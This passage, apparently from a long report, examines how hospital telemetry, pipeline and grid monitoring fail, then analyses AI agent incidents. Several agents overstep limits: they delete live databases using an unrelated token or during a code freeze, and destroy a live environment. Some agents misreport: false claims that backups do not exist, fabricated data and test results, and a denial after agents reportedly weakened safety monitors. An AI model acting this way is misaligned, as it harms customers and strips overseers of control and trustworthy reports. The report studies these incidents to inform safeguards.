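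Someone also has to decide which alarms a ward can do without. VA guidance recommends that hospitals with cardiac telemetry have a committee to set alarm limits for each unit. In Aurora, a senior nursing leader asked in September 2022 to revive such a committee, but it did not start work until October 2023. Without a committee or a named clinician in charge, an agent's request for approval to change an alarm might go to an IT manager, who can judge whether the change will work technically but not whether it is safe for patients.

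### Replacing the people who watch the screens

*Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center in Ohio plans to phase out dozens of telemetry technicians. The November article cites the Springfield News-Sun, which reported that new technology would "deliver real-time patient data directly to caregivers". A hospital spokesperson told the newspaper that the upgrade would support "more direct, responsive patient care".

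Wilkins describes this as replacement by AI, but the hospital's quoted statements do not mention AI. The system could be mainly middleware that sends alarms to nurses' phones. Either way, it would remove a person from the monitoring chain.

The union's public position is narrower than the headline suggests. A representative of SEIU District 1199 told the local television station WDTN that the union was meeting administrators to "determine next steps" for the affected workers. The safety objections come from Wilkins, who argues that the change could worsen alarm fatigue among nurses and make monitoring more vulnerable to internet outages and cyberattacks. He also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too readily. A local resident whose mother was in the hospital for surgery wrote on Facebook that several nurses expected more work.

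The technicians' duties make the concern about workload plausible. Mercy Health's *Telemetry Monitor Technician*, a job advertisement for the Springfield hospital, lists watching and interpreting heart rhythms, reporting changes and documenting patient data. Technicians also fetch supplies, deliver specimens to the laboratory and do clerical work. New monitoring software would not take over the errands. Nurses would also have to deal with any false alarms the technicians had been filtering out, unless the software filters them correctly.

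There is also a case for the hospital's plan. In Aurora, the warning reached a technician and went no further for about 19 minutes. That delay might not have happened if the system had also sent the four red alarms straight to the nurse's phone. At a VA hospital in Memphis, the VA Office of Inspector General found that a telemetry technician's failure to follow the required sequence of calls also delayed an emergency response and may have affected the outcome for a patient who died. A charge nurse there had also failed to assign a nurse to the patient, which may have added to the delay. Sending alarms directly to a phone would not have solved that problem if the system had no assigned nurse to alert.

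A technician watching the heart tracing, however, may recognise a dangerous rhythm even when its alarm is off, and may wonder why a bed whose alarms often sound has gone quiet. If a hospital removes the technician and relies on phone alerts, a mistake in the forwarding rules could leave nobody watching the patient's rhythm. Before making that change, the hospital would need another way to discover that alerts had stopped.

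Other hospitals have kept technicians and changed how they work. CommonSpirit, a hospital group, says that Saint Joseph Hospital has used a central monitoring unit in Phoenix, Arizona, since April 2023. Technicians there focus on watching patients' heart rhythms and notify the hospital's nurses when they see an abnormal one. This removes distractions such as errands, but the unit depends on a long-distance connection. Cleveland Clinic says that electrocardiogram software assists the technicians in its own central unit, which operates around the clock. Both organisations are describing their own systems, and neither compares patient outcomes with those at a hospital that removed its technicians.

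The best reported results for automated alerts come from St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026) describes how the network uses the Deterioration Index, a program from the health-records company Epic that combines vital signs and laboratory results into a score from 0 to 100. When the score rises above 60, the program alerts a remote centre where a nurse watches three screens showing the status of all patients. If a patient is deteriorating quickly, alerts can also go directly to their care team or the rapid response unit.

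St. Luke's says the approach contributed to a 34% fall in cardiac arrests between 2022 and 2024 and a 12% fall in emergency transfers to intensive care. Survival among patients who had a cardiac arrest rose from 24% to 36%. These before-and-after figures are encouraging, but they come from the network itself and have no comparison group. Staffing, the mix of patients and other safety work may have changed over the same two years, so the figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the software.

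They also provide little support for removing technicians. St. Luke's uses the program as an additional check, not a replacement for in-person monitoring. The Inquirer described a case in which a nurse noticed that a patient's heart rate was high, and a critical-care doctor arrived before she could open the chart because the program had detected falling oxygen. The score that triggers an alert, 60, is also a setting. If someone accidentally raised it to 90, the remote centre would receive fewer alerts, and staff could wrongly conclude that patients were healthier.

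## Control rooms that lost sight of the process: Bellingham 1999 and the 2003 blackout

Operators of pipelines and power grids also depend on software that a routine change can disable. On 10 June 1999, the computers controlling a petrol pipeline in Washington State stopped responding after a technician added records to a database, and about ten minutes later the pipeline burst. On 14 August 2003, the alarms at an Ohio electricity company failed without its operators noticing, about two hours before a blackout that affected an estimated 50 million people. Official investigators found that each accident also had several other causes.

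### Database work on a live pipeline computer

Olympic Pipe Line Company ran about 400 miles of fuel pipeline from a control room in Renton, Washington. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington* (2002), describes a SCADA system with two identical computers. One ran the pipeline while the other copied its data, ready to take over if the first failed.

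Shortly before 15:00, the system administrator began adding records to the database of past readings, to store data on pump vibration. He was a pipeline controller on a temporary assignment and had no formal training in the SCADA software or the computers' operating system. The software allowed him to work on the computer that was running the pipeline, and he did. The error log was clean at first, but at about 15:10 it began to show errors in that database. He checked the format of his records several times, found nothing wrong, decided that the cause was elsewhere and left the control centre.

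Nobody warned the controller in charge of the line, who was about to switch delivery from one terminal to another. A switch normally raises the pressure, and controllers usually responded by starting a second pump at the unattended Woodinville station. At 15:18:58 the controller's command to start that pump failed.

The computer normally collected readings about every three seconds. At 15:19 the interval grew to about 30 seconds, and two minutes later to more than 400, so a reading could be almost seven minutes old. The controller telephoned an electrician at the Allen station, who shut down a pump there by hand. Nobody was at Woodinville to start the other pump.

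The rising pressure then triggered automatic systems that shut down pumps along the line and closed a valve at the inlet of the Bayview terminal, whose pipes could not take the line's full pressure. As the valve closed, the pressure just upstream of it jumped from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi) in about a minute. At about 15:28 the pipe burst in Bellingham, about 23 miles up the line.

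About 237,000 gallons of petrol escaped into a creek that runs through a park. The petrol caught fire about an hour and a half later and burned along a mile and a half of the creek. Two ten-year-old boys died of their burns, and an 18-year-old man drowned after the fumes overcame him.

By the time of the rupture, the administrator had returned and was trying to switch control of the pipeline to the second computer. That computer had already copied the new records, and it never ran properly. He switched back to the first computer, a supervisor deleted the new records, and at 15:48 the readings returned to their normal rate.

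The NTSB concluded that the database work had "likely" caused the slowdown. The evidence is mainly the timing, since the trouble began soon after the administrator entered the records and ended after the supervisor deleted them. The administrator also noticed a typing error in the records that he said had not been there earlier. The companies involved and the software supplier later entered faulty records on purpose, repeatedly, but could not reproduce the slowdown. The computers had been using 75 to 80% of their capacity on average, and investigators could not tell whether that mattered.

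Poor record-keeping also hampered the investigation. All of Olympic's operators shared one login with full administrator rights, so the system could not show who had done what. Twenty log files were missing, including the second computer's log of the slowdown, and nobody at Olympic could explain why. Investigators found no evidence of an intruder.

### The damaged pipe and the faulty valve

The pipe had been weak since 1994, when a construction crew enlarging a water treatment plant struck it with digging equipment and gouged the steel. Inspection tools run through it in 1996 and 1997 detected anomalies in that area, but Olympic decided not to dig there.

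Where the pipe burst, a gouge had removed about 20% of the wall's thickness. The pressure there was about 1,433 psi according to a computer model, slightly below the 1,440 psi that Olympic allowed on that section. The pipe had held 1,820 psi in a test after its installation in 1966, so an undamaged pipe could have withstood the surge.

A relief valve at Bayview should have diverted excess fuel to a tank before the inlet valve had to close. The manufacturer had supplied it with parts for a much lower pressure. Olympic's mechanics replaced a spring and tightened the adjustment, which made the valve unreliable. In tests after the accident, it stayed shut at almost 800 psi, although it was set to open at 650.

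Bayview opened in December 1998, and its inlet valve closed because of high pressure 41 times in the six months before the accident. Those closures are the best evidence of what the computer failure contributed. Each time, controllers with a working SCADA system kept the pressure upstream of the valve to 1,339 psi or less, and the damaged pipe held. On 10 June, the day of the accident, the pressure reached about 1,500 psi.

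The NTSB was more confident in some of its conclusions about the three failures than in others. It wrote that an undamaged pipe would likely have withstood the pressure, that a controller with responsive computers "probably" could have prevented the surge, and that fixing the relief valve "may have" prevented it. It listed the database work among the probable causes, along with the damage to the pipe and Olympic's failures to inspect, test and investigate. Calling the disaster a computer failure would ignore most of these causes, but the database work turned an old weakness into a rupture that afternoon.

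### Restarting a broken pipeline

The unresponsive computer was an evident failure, since two controllers noticed it within minutes, but the rupture was not evident to them. When the screens recovered, the line appeared to have shut down because the Bayview valve had closed. This had happened many times before, and the controllers had restarted the line without trouble each time.

One set of readings did show the burst. The pressure upstream of the Bayview valve had shot up and then dropped to 230 psi within about two minutes. The second computer recorded this, but the data probably did not reach the controller until 16:04 or shortly afterwards, when the administrator restarted that machine. Bayview had been open for six months, but Olympic still had no screen for its pressure trends, so the controller would have had to build one himself.

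He reopened the valve at 16:11 with his supervisor's approval. Olympic's manual required a pressure test of each section after an unexpected valve closure if no leak was apparent, but the company did not treat the closures at Bayview as abnormal. The pumps started again at 16:16, and fuel flowed towards the break.

The pipeline had leak-detection software, but it used data from the SCADA system and needed at least 15 minutes of baseline readings. The software issued an alert at 16:29, five minutes after residents began calling the emergency services about the smell. At about 16:30, an Olympic employee on his way home telephoned the control room to report petrol fumes at the creek. Valves on either side of the break closed at 16:34. Olympic estimated that about a third of the lost fuel escaped because of the restart.

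According to a press release from NTSB (2002), the controller did not recognise the rupture promptly because of the SCADA problems. The full report is less definite, because the pressure data may have been available a few minutes before he reopened the valve, and nobody knows whether he would have looked at them. He and his supervisor declined to speak to the investigators because of a criminal investigation.

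### An Ohio control room without alarms

FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio lost a smaller part of their system than Olympic's controllers did, and took much longer to realise it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon. FirstEnergy ran its network with an energy management system, which combines SCADA with software for analysing the grid. The system sounded an alarm and displayed a message when a line or another important piece of equipment entered a problematic state.

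The last valid alarm came in at 14:14, and the alarm software stalled soon afterwards. The rest of the system generally kept collecting measurements, and operators could still send commands. But to notice a lost line, they would have had to search repeatedly through many separate displays, and they had no reason to do so. An alarm system can warn operators of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such function.

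GE Energy, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a programming error in which two processes change the same data at almost the same time. Ordinary tests can easily miss this kind of error because it depends on precise timing.

Several remote consoles then stopped working at 14:20, and the main server that hosted the alarm software failed at 14:41. Its programs moved to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each time, the system paged an IT engineer, and the IT staff worked on the problem. But for more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly.

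Olympic and FirstEnergy each had a spare computer, but neither spare helped. A spare protects against broken hardware, but it protects much less if it runs the same faulty software or copies the same bad data.

Other companies could see that something was wrong. At 14:27 a major line tripped (disconnected automatically) and then reconnected. The neighbouring utility American Electric Power telephoned FirstEnergy about it at 14:32, but FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it. According to the task force, the operators unknowingly relied on outdated information and used it to discount what others told them. A company's own instruments are normally better evidence about its lines than a neighbour's telephone call, which helps to explain the mistake.

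At 15:05 FirstEnergy lost another major line, and its operators did not know. Two more followed, and all three had touched trees that the company had failed to cut back.

### A regional tool that stayed off after a repair

MISO, a regional coordinator, was supposed to watch for problems across several companies' networks, including FirstEnergy's. It used a state estimator, which combines measurements with a mathematical model of the grid to calculate voltages and power flows. It also used contingency analysis, which starts from those results and simulates the loss of a line or power station to check whether the rest of the grid could keep operating.

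At about 12:15 the state estimator produced a result with too large an error because its model still included an Indiana line that was out of service. To investigate, an analyst turned off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the line's status and by 13:07 had good results from both tools. He then forgot to turn the trigger back on and went to lunch.

Staff discovered this at about 14:40. They restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again because a different line had tripped at 14:02 and the model still showed it as connected. A MISO operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service. Staff learned that it was out only after the operator called a neighbouring coordinator at 15:29.

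| Time | FirstEnergy | MISO |
|---|---|---|
| 13:07 | | Analyst has good results but leaves automatic runs off |
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm | |
| 14:40 | | Staff discover that automatic runs are off |
| 14:41 | Main alarm server fails | |
| 14:54 | Backup server fails | |
| 15:05 | First of three major lines trips on a tree | Estimator still fails because of a wrong line status |
| 15:41 | | Both tools give good results again |
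| 16:04 | | Tools are back in automatic operation |
| 16:06 | Loss of a further line starts the wider cascade | |

Staff had restored the forgotten trigger at 14:40, so it did not directly cause MISO's lack of a working analysis after 15:05. But it did delay the discovery of the second error. If the estimator had been running automatically at 14:02, it would have failed within minutes, and staff could have started looking for the cause more than half an hour sooner. At the pace they later worked, they might have finished at about the time FirstEnergy lost the first of the three lines.

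MISO considered both tools still under development in August 2003. It also had no signed agreement giving it authority over FirstEnergy, although the task force found that it should have issued instructions anyway. A working analysis would have given MISO an earlier warning, but MISO would still have had to persuade FirstEnergy to act.

### How much the missing alarms mattered

Just before the line tripped at 15:05, the grid could have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, including the loss of that line. After the trip, it was no longer secure against the next failure. The industry's rules gave a company 30 minutes to return its network to a safe state, and the uncontrolled cascade began about an hour after the trip. With working alarms, FirstEnergy's operators would have had that hour to respond.

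They might not have used it well. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, so even an operator who knew about the lost line might not have realised how little margin remained. Investigators also found no evidence of an effective plan for manually disconnecting some customers to protect the rest of the network. The task force sorted the causes into four groups: FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own system, its operators' lack of awareness, its neglect of the trees, and weak support from the regional organisations.

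The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) set the industry's reliability standards at the time, but compliance was voluntary. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This fairly describes FirstEnergy. Any large program can stall, but the company had no way of telling operators when one did, no effective routine for IT staff and the control room to communicate, no effective test of its monitoring tools after repairs, and no second tool for seeing the state of the network.

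### What pipeline companies have to check

The US government published a rule for pipeline control rooms in 2009, ten years after the Bellingham accident (*Pipeline Safety*, Federal Register). Companies had until August 2012 to implement the rule's alarm-management provisions, according to *Control Room Management*, a guide from PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator.

The wording in force on 6 August 2026 appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control room management*, the section for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids such as petrol. Several of its requirements apply directly to the ways in which monitoring can fail:

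- When a company adds or moves field equipment, or makes another change to equipment or SCADA displays that affects safety, it has to compare the displays with the equipment point by point.
- It has to test any backup SCADA system, and its communication plan for operating the pipeline manually, every calendar year and at least every 15 months.
- Every month, it has to identify safety-related points where staff have stopped collecting readings, suppressed alarms or entered values by hand for longer than the work required.
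- It has to verify the limits and descriptions of safety-related alarms every year, and whenever someone calibrates or changes the instruments.
- It has to coordinate changes that could affect the control room with the people who work there.

The monthly check could catch silenced alarms like those in Aurora, because someone has to look for them even when nothing seems wrong. But an alarm could still be disabled for weeks before anyone noticed, so the check does more to shorten such failures than to prevent them.

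The rule would have been less certain to prevent the database problem at Olympic. Comparing displays with equipment might have revealed nothing, because the new records changed neither. The requirement to coordinate changes is more relevant, because a controller who knew about the work could have postponed the delivery switch or asked the administrator to wait.

After the accident, the NTSB recommended that the regulator advise companies to develop and test SCADA database changes on a separate computer, and Olympic bought one. The control-room rule does not require a separate test computer. It refers to an industry standard, API RP 1168, for the details of managing changes.

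### What grid operators have to monitor

NERC's later standards specifically address the failure at FirstEnergy. *TOP-010-1* requires a company that operates transmission lines or balances supply and demand to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on regional coordinators such as MISO.

NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives "heartbeat" and "watchdog" monitors as examples. A typical heartbeat monitor checks for a regular signal from the alarm software and warns operators if the signal stops. The monitor can be part of the same system or separate from it, but it should keep working if the alarm software stalls. At FirstEnergy, such a monitor could have alerted the operators shortly after 14:14, about 50 minutes before the first of the three lines tripped.

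NERC's *TOP-010-1(i)*, a revised version of the standard, accepts operator logs, computer printouts or system specifications as evidence that a company has the required monitor. A specification can show that the monitor exists, but not that it still works or that operators would understand its warning.

A heartbeat also shows only that the alarm software is running, not that the right alarms are switched on. Certrec's *Summary of NERC Penalties*, by a consultancy that advises power companies, describes a case at the Southwest Power Pool, a regional coordinator in the central United States. An automated verification process corrupted a database and changed the alarm flags for some equipment, so the coordinator's system was not properly monitoring that equipment or raising alarms for it. Staff identified the problem on 15 May 2017 and restored the settings the same day. The summary attributes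 the problem to a fault in the database software and insufficient checks before the new model went live. The alarm software was presumably still running, in which case a heartbeat monitor would have shown nothing unusual.

### Giving an agent the same maintenance work

Routine maintenance set off the trouble at Olympic and MISO, and a programming error stopped FirstEnergy's alarms. None of this involved malice or AI. A company that gives an AI agent the same maintenance work takes on the same hazard, because the danger comes from changing software while operators are relying on it.

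An agent doing the administrator's job at Olympic could have checked the error log before the first error appeared, found it clean, and reported success. An agent told to watch the log for an hour might have done better than the administrator by seeing the errors at 15:10 and deleting the records at once. But somebody would have had to think of that instruction, and the agent would have had to suspect records that looked correct.

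A separate test computer is as useful for an agent as for a person. The agent could have full access to the test machine and none to the live one, and a trained employee could review the results and install the change. However, the investigators' tests at Olympic failed to reproduce the slowdown even with faulty records, so a test beforehand might not have revealed it either. Staff would still need to choose a quiet time, tell the controllers and have a quick way to undo the change. Olympic's administrator was a pipeline controller, and he still made his change just before a delivery switch. An agent would have no information about upcoming switches unless the company gave it access to the schedule.

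The analyst at MISO got the correct result he wanted before he had restored the tool to normal operation. An agent could stop at the same point if it treated the correct result as the end of its task. A list of temporary changes would help a person or an agent undo them all. The software could also turn the trigger back on after a fixed time, and operators' screens could show the age of the latest result, so a forgotten setting would not stay hidden.

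At both Olympic and FirstEnergy, technical staff received warnings that did not reach the operators. An agent that handles such warnings should tell the control room before it starts a repair and, as with heart monitors, test the whole chain afterwards.

An alarm monitor could reveal some of these mistakes if the agent cannot disable it. NERC's guidance lets a company build the monitor into the same system as the alarm software, where one administrator account may control both. A monitor on a separate computer, with an account the agent cannot use, would avoid that problem.

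## AI agents that damaged live systems, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. Another agent contributed to an outage at Amazon in December 2025. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. No patient or industrial process depended on these systems, but the agents were doing the kind of technical work that hospitals and utilities also need on the computers that support their monitoring.

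### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the software for testing changes. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

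To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent a single command to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control the service, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds. The volume held the live database, and the backups attached to it also disappeared from view.

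Crane noticed quickly, and within ten minutes had contacted Railway's chief executive publicly on X. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI. Crane's post supports that date, saying that Railway advertised a product for AI agents on 23 April, "the day before our incident". News reports often mention 30 hours, which in Crane's post is the time since the deletion, during which Railway had been unable to tell him whether it could recover the data. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) describes the 30 hours as downtime, but by then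 Crane had restored a three-month-old backup and the rental firms were working again, with large gaps in their records.

On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the missing data. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes the post and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. He explains that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps off-site copies in case of disaster. The missing records therefore disrupted the business for about three days. Some of that time was lost to a misunderstanding. A Railway employee told Chandler that a support engineer had thought the request was already being dealt with.

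Railway confirmed that it received the deletion command, but the agent's reason for sending it is less certain. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the command would affect only the staging environment. It also quoted its own rule against destructive commands. Futurism cautions that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. The agent wrote the explanation after the deletion, so it may not describe what led to the command.

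Railway already had a safeguard that could have limited the damage. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to cancel the deletion, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained this difference to another customer, who had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

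### Amazon: a 13-hour outage and a dispute about its cause

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a live service in mid-December 2025. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, use the service to analyse their spending. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) reports that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours.

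Employees told the newspaper that Amazon gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but the engineers did not require this in this case. A senior employee said engineers had let the agent "resolve an issue without intervention". Neither the newspaper nor Amazon explains what the issue was, how staff discovered the outage or how they restored the service.

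Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a company assigns to an account), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. Kiro requests authorisation by default, but Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". In its public reply, Amazon said the interruption was brief, affected only one service in one of 39 geographic regions, and led to no customer enquiries, but did not dispute that Kiro made the change. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

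The two sides also disagree about which part of Amazon an earlier disruption affected. Employees said that another of the company's AI tools had been involved in it. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

A similar dispute followed some later outages. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. Amazon said only one of them involved AI, and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI. The company sells Kiro to customers, so it has a commercial reason to play down the tool's role. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and some employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work, given the risk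 of error. They also said Amazon had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

Kiro apparently chose a destructive repair, and a badly configured role let it proceed without a second person's approval. The accounts are compatible on both points.

### Replit: a deletion followed by false information

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's agent. The app's database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin had put the project under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system.

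During the freeze, the agent ran a command that deleted the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* quotes screenshots in which the agent wrote that the database had appeared empty and that it had acted without permission. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the incident to 18 July, the day Lemkin posted about it. The agent could reach the live data from a development session because Replit did not yet automatically separate development and live databases.

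The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state and that no automatic backups existed. Both statements were wrong, and he recovered the data. According to a description quoted in The Stack (2025), the rollback feature also reverses database changes. Lemkin could not tell whether the agent had invented its answer or lacked the information. Someone who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

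The agent had produced other false information before the deletion. CPO Magazine reports that it generated fake data and reports and misstated the result of a software test. According to Gizmodo, the agent admitted on day 7 of the project that it had been "lazy and deceptive", and the deletion happened on day 8. The fake data therefore cannot have been an attempt to hide the deletion.

The practical damage was modest. heise online describes the project as a demo app and puts the loss at around 100 hours of Lemkin's work. Most of the public evidence comes from his posts and screenshots, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and called it "unacceptable". Replit then separated development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and began work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes.

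For a hospital, the false answer about backups may be the more important part of this case. After a fault on an alarm server, IT staff might ask the agent that maintains the server whether alerts are reaching nurses. They need a check that does not depend on the agent's answer, such as sending a test alarm to a phone.

### Would a narrower credential have been enough?

Amazon describes its outage as an access-control failure, not an AI failure. Several security executives said much the same about PocketOS in Alger (2026), *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*. One of them, Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio, said the agent had "guessed wrong with root access", meaning unlimited permissions. Nicole Carignan of Darktrace disagreed and blamed the lack of rules that an agent cannot ignore. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called it an access-control failure but added that a token with narrower permissions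 would not fix everything, because the agent could still act irreversibly on an unchecked guess. All three work for companies that sell security products, and each recommended the general kind of controls their industry sells.

There is a strong argument for blaming access at PocketOS. A token limited to the staging environment or to managing web addresses could not have deleted the live database, whatever the agent did. Crane told a critic, in a reply quoted by PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), that "our mistake was having a production key on our computer".

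Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says that every Railway token carried full permissions. Abdelwahab says that customers could limit a token to one project or environment, but concedes that the process for creating one did not make this choice clear. The token types he lists restrict where a token works but do not appear to restrict what it can do there. So if PocketOS needed a token to manage web addresses for its live service, one limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live database.

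Narrower credentials limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't stop it from making bad decisions. With a staging-only token, the PocketOS agent could still have deleted a staging volume without being asked, though this would have done much less harm. At Replit, separate databases would have protected the live data, but no permission setting could have stopped the agent from giving a false answer about backups.

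The table estimates what four safeguards would have done, judging by the public accounts.

| Safeguard | PocketOS | Amazon | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential that cannot reach the live system | Would have prevented the loss | Impractical, since the agent was working on a live service | Would have prevented the loss |
| Credential that does not allow deletion | Would have prevented the loss | Would probably have prevented the outage, but might have blocked a legitimate repair | Would probably have prevented the loss, but might have blocked normal database changes |
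| A person's approval for each destructive step | Likely to help, since nobody had asked for a deletion | Likely to help if the reviewer understood the plan | Likely to help, since Lemkin had ordered a freeze |
| 48-hour delay before a volume disappears | Would have allowed a quick recovery | Unclear | Unlikely to help, since the agent changed data inside the database |

The last row shows a general limit of Railway's new safeguard. In a forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a command had erased data inside a live database. The customer was told that these were "two very different scenarios". Railway can keep a deleted disk for two days, but changing the data on a disk doesn't delete the disk, so the delay never starts.

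Limiting an agent's permissions helps least when its job requires dangerous ones. Chandler describes such a case at DataTalks.Club, an online community. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, published an account in March 2026. He was using Claude Code, another coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. The agent mistakenly created duplicate infrastructure and deleted the live database while trying to clean up. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev concluded that he should not have let the agent run commands that change or destroy infrastructure. He also added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection.

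An agent that adjusts oxygen alarm limits also needs permission to change them, so restricting it to one ward protects only patients in other wards. To protect patients in that ward, a clinician would have to approve each new limit, or the software would have to refuse limits outside a range that clinicians had set.

Amazon is right that people with the same permissions make the same kind of mistake. The administrator at Olympic Pipe Line did database work on a live computer because the software allowed it. But the misconfigured role explains only why Kiro could delete the environment, not why it chose deletion as the repair. A colleague can read an ordinary script before it runs, but an agent chooses its commands as it works, so a company that gives it a role has to be prepared for anything the role allows. The damage required both the failure in access control and the failure in the agent's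 judgement.

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no figures. Three incidents are not enough to compare error rates with and without AI tools, and controlled tests are better suited to that.

### The search for a case in a hospital or control room

A search in October 2026 found no public report of an AI agent disabling patient monitoring or a control-room alarm. Alger's article quotes a hypothetical example from John Gallagher of Viakoo, in which an agent in charge of a building's systems locks people inside and raises the temperature to a deadly level.

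The closest real event involved the monitoring of AI models. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents on routine coding jobs had weakened its internal monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation, according to Ghaffary (2026) in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. The Korea Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* that one agent denied doing so.

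A lack of reports does not show that nothing has happened. The three main incidents became public because a founder was angry, employees spoke to a newspaper and a customer was posting about his project every day. Hospitals have reasons to say less, because they must protect patient confidentiality and may expect a lawsuit. The law requires them to report only some events. At the VA hospital in Aurora, nobody filed a patient-safety report even after a death and a colleague's warning about silenced alarms.

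A hospital might also miss an agent's part in an incident. If the agent works through an employee's account, the log may show only the employee's name. The software may also overwrite that entry before the investigation starts, as can happen in San Antonio after 90 days.

On the other hand, agents may have had few opportunities to cause such an accident. Few executives in the Bessemer and Bain survey reported agents in clinical work, and no comparable figure exists for agents that maintain monitoring servers. The public record doesn't show whether the lack of known cases means that such accidents are rare, that few agents have the necessary access, or that hospitals miss the accidents or keep them private.

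Reports of agents exceeding their instructions are common elsewhere. Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. A rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period.

### What hospitals share with these companies

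Parts of a hospital's monitoring run on the same kinds of components as PocketOS's service. A server that forwards alarms to phones needs a record of which nurse is responsible for which bed, and may keep it in an ordinary database. If an agent deleted that database, the server could still receive every alarm but have no record of which nurse to send it to.

Hospitals can also have forgotten credentials. A technician may leave a password in a script so that a backup can run overnight, and the account may have far more access than the backup needs. Some healthcare leaders in Imprivata's survey described ad hoc provisioning, which would make it harder to know which of these accounts an agent can reach.

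The people affected in both cases also depended on suppliers. The rental firms were customers of PocketOS, and the deletion happened at Railway, a company they had no dealings with. Similarly, doctors relied on Philips' home-monitoring service, and some of their patients' recordings were withheld because a step had been disabled. A hospital could forbid agents on its own servers and still depend on a supplier that uses them.

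Hospitals are better protected in some ways. A bedside monitor measures and sounds its alarm without a central server, whereas PocketOS kept its customers' bookings in one database. Railway designed its API to let programs create and delete infrastructure over the internet. Outsiders generally have no such direct access to monitoring equipment, so an agent would usually need an account on the hospital's own network. Hospitals also have downtime procedures, whereas Crane had to improvise over a weekend. Many have change control too, although Amazon's case shows that engineers can leave out an approval that would normally apply.

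The most serious difference is that the loss of an alarm can go unnoticed, whereas a missing booking is obvious as soon as the customer arrives at the rental counter. PocketOS also got its data back, and the rental firms could then correct their records. A hospital can restore an alarm setting from a backup, but too late to respond to an emergency that the alarm has already missed.

Deleting and recreating an environment, as Kiro reportedly planned to do, would be particularly risky for a central station. The program might then start normally and show every patient's heart rhythm, but use the manufacturer's default alarm limits instead of the ones staff had set. If a doctor had asked for a call when a patient's oxygen fell below 88%, that limit could be gone. A 48-hour undo would help only if someone compared the limits with the doctor's orders in that time.

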